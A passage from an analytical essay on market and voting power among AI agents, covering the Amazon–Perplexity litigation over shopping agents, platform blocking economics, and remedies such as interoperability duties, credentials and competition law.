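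The five could avoid this by signing an agreement that takes effect only if all of them join. Software agents may be good at arranging such agreements quickly, as Krier hopes. The original bloc needs only one more vote, so it could still break the alliance by winning over a single member unless the agreement is binding, as in the A-B-C game.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

A platform can exclude an agent without winning a vote. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the best-documented case. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

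Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. Amazon sued that November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that it accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf. The argument centred on the user-agent string, a short label that identifies the type of visiting software to a website. Perplexity had decided not to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

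In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued, but the appeals court soon put the order on hold. According to the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s JOLT Digest, the district judge held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's consent.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law, which punishes entering a computer without authorisation, because it was the customer who entered Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The court was also wary of Amazon's reading of the law because it could have exposed customers to prosecution. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider,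 but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling was still in place on 10 September.

The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to deal with anyone's agent. Judge Smith limited it to the anti-hacking laws and the facts before the court, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept, which Amazon then did. In September, the company filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and, at about the same time, blocked Meta's Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December 2026, a judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, so neither side had yet won (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

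### Reasons for and against the block

Amazon argues that an agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part. It compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which need the cooperation of the restaurants whose meals they sell. It also argues that agents put customers' accounts at risk and may not find the best price or delivery option. The appeals court found the evidence for these harms weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon's.

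Perplexity compares the assistant to an ordinary browser that fills in a customer's address and card number at checkout, and says users have the right to choose their own AI. It attributes the block to commercial motives, saying in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site. Amazon's advertising business is worth $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its annual revenue, according to UA.News, so the company could lose substantial revenue if agents ignore its advertisements. The security concerns may still be valid. The finance chief of JPMorgan Chase, which earns nothing from sponsored search results, has also called agents' use of shared passwords "not secure".

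Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a browser or a delivery app. A browser is the customer's tool, so a shop that accepts the customer has little reason to object to it, whereas a delivery app is a separate business with its own interests. Comet's assistant is like a browser in that it runs on the customer's machine. Muse looks more like a delivery app if Meta takes a commission on what Muse buys, although Muse also acts on a user's instructions.

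*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* sides mostly with users. It proposes that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent instead. Agents should declare who they act for, platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and any restriction should address a concrete harm in the least restrictive way available. These duties need to come together, because if agents must identify themselves while platforms remain free to turn them away, identification only makes them easier to exclude.

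### What gives the platform its power

A simple calculation shows when blocking pays. Suppose a store earns $8 on each order and another $2 from the advertisements a customer sees while shopping. An agent that skips the advertisements brings in only the $8. If the store blocks the agent, a share $q$ of its users will shop in the store themselves and the rest will go elsewhere. Blocking is worth more when

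$$q\,(8+2) > 8, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.8$$

If 90 percent of customers would stay with the store without their agent, the store earns an average of $9 per customer by blocking the agent and $8 by admitting it. The agent's developer could then get access by paying the store at least $1 per order. If only 70 percent would stay, blocking earns $7, and the store would earn more by admitting the agent for free. The store's bargaining power comes from customers who would rather give up their agent than the store.

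Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers buy through outside agents because it isn't yet easier than going to the shop directly. He later said that Amazon could admit such agents if there were a fair exchange of value. By then, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. In November, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the companies were discussing lifting the block but had not reached a deal. Advertising and search results were among the main issues. From the calculation, we would expect such talks when both sides have something to offer, though a payment from Meta could raise the prices that users pay.

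Other shops limit what a single platform can do. The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shopping agents. Target admits agents in some cases and blocks them in others. But eBay's terms prohibit unapproved agents that place orders without human review, and in November Muse lost some or all of its access to eBay's listings. If the large marketplaces all refuse outside agents, even without coordinating, a user can't escape the block by changing shops.

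Some exclusion is accidental. Engadget reports that tests meant to stop bots interrupted Meta's Muse at Walmart, even though the two companies are partners. Since 15 September, Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on new websites that use its service. Owners can change this setting, but those who never look at it will block agents without having decided to.

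### What each remedy would change

Each of the following remedies acts on a different source of power, so a remedy that works against one kind of concentration may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for every principal | How much the others need each vote | Deadlock |
| Open membership | Whether members can refuse a newcomer | Less reason to set up an agreement |
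| Hidden provider labels | What agents can form factions around | Principals can't see how many of them rely on one model |
| Interoperability duties | Whether a platform can refuse outside agents | Security risks and lost revenue |
| A baseline agent for everyone | Who has an agent at all | Public expense and dependence on a single provider |
| Agent credentials | Whether others can trust an agent | Exclusion of agents without credentials |
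| Competition law | Which agreements and conduct are legal | Slow cases, and a risk to alliances of weak principals |

If all nine votes are necessary, each of the six players has a veto, and the index of the bloc of four falls from 2/3 to 1/6. A milder rule requiring six votes can backfire, because the bloc's index stays at 2/3 while the five outsiders can no longer pass anything without it.

Unanimity quickly becomes harder to reach as the group grows. If each of nine principals has a 90 percent chance of gaining from a motion, all nine gain from only 39 percent of motions, while a majority gains from more than 99 percent. Better proposals would help, but GPT-4.1 rarely found them in Ali's first experiment. Vetoes are therefore better suited to decisions that could seriously harm one principal than to everyday business.

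*Open membership.* In the discount game with equal shares, C gets a third if it can join an order without permission and nothing if A and B can refuse. Suppose A and B must first spend 0.35 each to set up the joint order. With closed membership, each ends up with $0.5 - 0.35 = 0.15$. If C can join for free, A and B each get $0.33 - 0.35$, a small loss, so they never start and all three get nothing. An entry fee solves this by splitting the total cost of 0.7 equally among the three, so that each gains 0.1. Someone then has to make sure the fee reflects the real cost, because members could use a high fee to keep newcomers out.

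*Hidden labels.* Hiding agents' model families stopped factions from forming in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments and is easy to try. It can't prevent copies of a model from independently reaching the same conclusion, and it could make this harder to notice. If eight of nine principals use the same model, they should know that one flaw could affect all eight votes. Whoever runs the committee can tell the principals which models are in use without telling their agents.

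An interoperability duty, which requires a platform to admit authorised agents, directly limits the platform's power to refuse them. In the example where 90 percent of customers would stay, the duty would cost the store $1 per customer. The store might recover this by raising prices or by making its site awkward for agents to use. Regulators would have to check for such obstacles, and might have to decide what fee a platform can charge.

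The duty would also need exceptions, because agents can cause problems. The Paypers describes how people could use Muse to hold items at The RealReal, a second-hand fashion site, by repeatedly adding them to a shopping cart. A limit on how long anyone can hold an item would solve this without banning agents. For banks, a secure way to give an agent limited permission would be better than a duty to accept shared passwords.

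*Baseline agents.* *Agentic Inequality* discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have access to a useful agent. This would help most where people now have nobody to act for them. But the paper warns that a government which guarantees access through one provider could lock users in and weaken competition. On the committee of nine, a single free agent could give every principal the same model, so that one default influences nine votes instead of four. Vouchers that people can spend with any approved provider would reduce this risk, unless everyone chooses the same one. Neither approach helps if the platform refuses to admit the agent.

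*Credentials.* A credential could show who an agent acts for and what it may sign, which would answer some of Amazon's objections and make the agent's promises easier to trust. But credentials harm honest agents that don't have them. Suppose a marketplace gains $1 from each honest agent and loses $9 from each dishonest one. It faces 100 agents that it can't tell apart, 8 of them dishonest. Admitting everyone earns $92 - 72 = 20$ dollars, so the marketplace lets them all in.

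Now 60 of the honest agents obtain credentials. The remaining group has 32 honest agents and 8 dishonest ones, and admitting them would lose $72 - 32 = 40$ dollars. The marketplace excludes the whole group, including the honest agents it used to admit. Credentials therefore need to be cheap and easy to get, and their issuer needs supervision because it also gains power over which agents are admitted.

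Under competition law, courts can penalise cartels, boycotts and some conduct by dominant firms. If a platform admitted one company's agent on the condition that it shut out that company's rivals, the deal would resemble the exclusive contracts that Rasmusen and colleagues analysed. The reports on Amazon's talks with Meta mention no such condition. Some AI users have already brought a proposed class action that accuses the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

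Such cases can take years. Cartel law also targets agreements, and copies of one model that vote alike may never have made one. Strict enforcement could even protect a strong buyer from its suppliers. If nine competing farmers had their agents bargain jointly with a supermarket chain, they might get a fairer price, but a court could treat their alliance as price-fixing.
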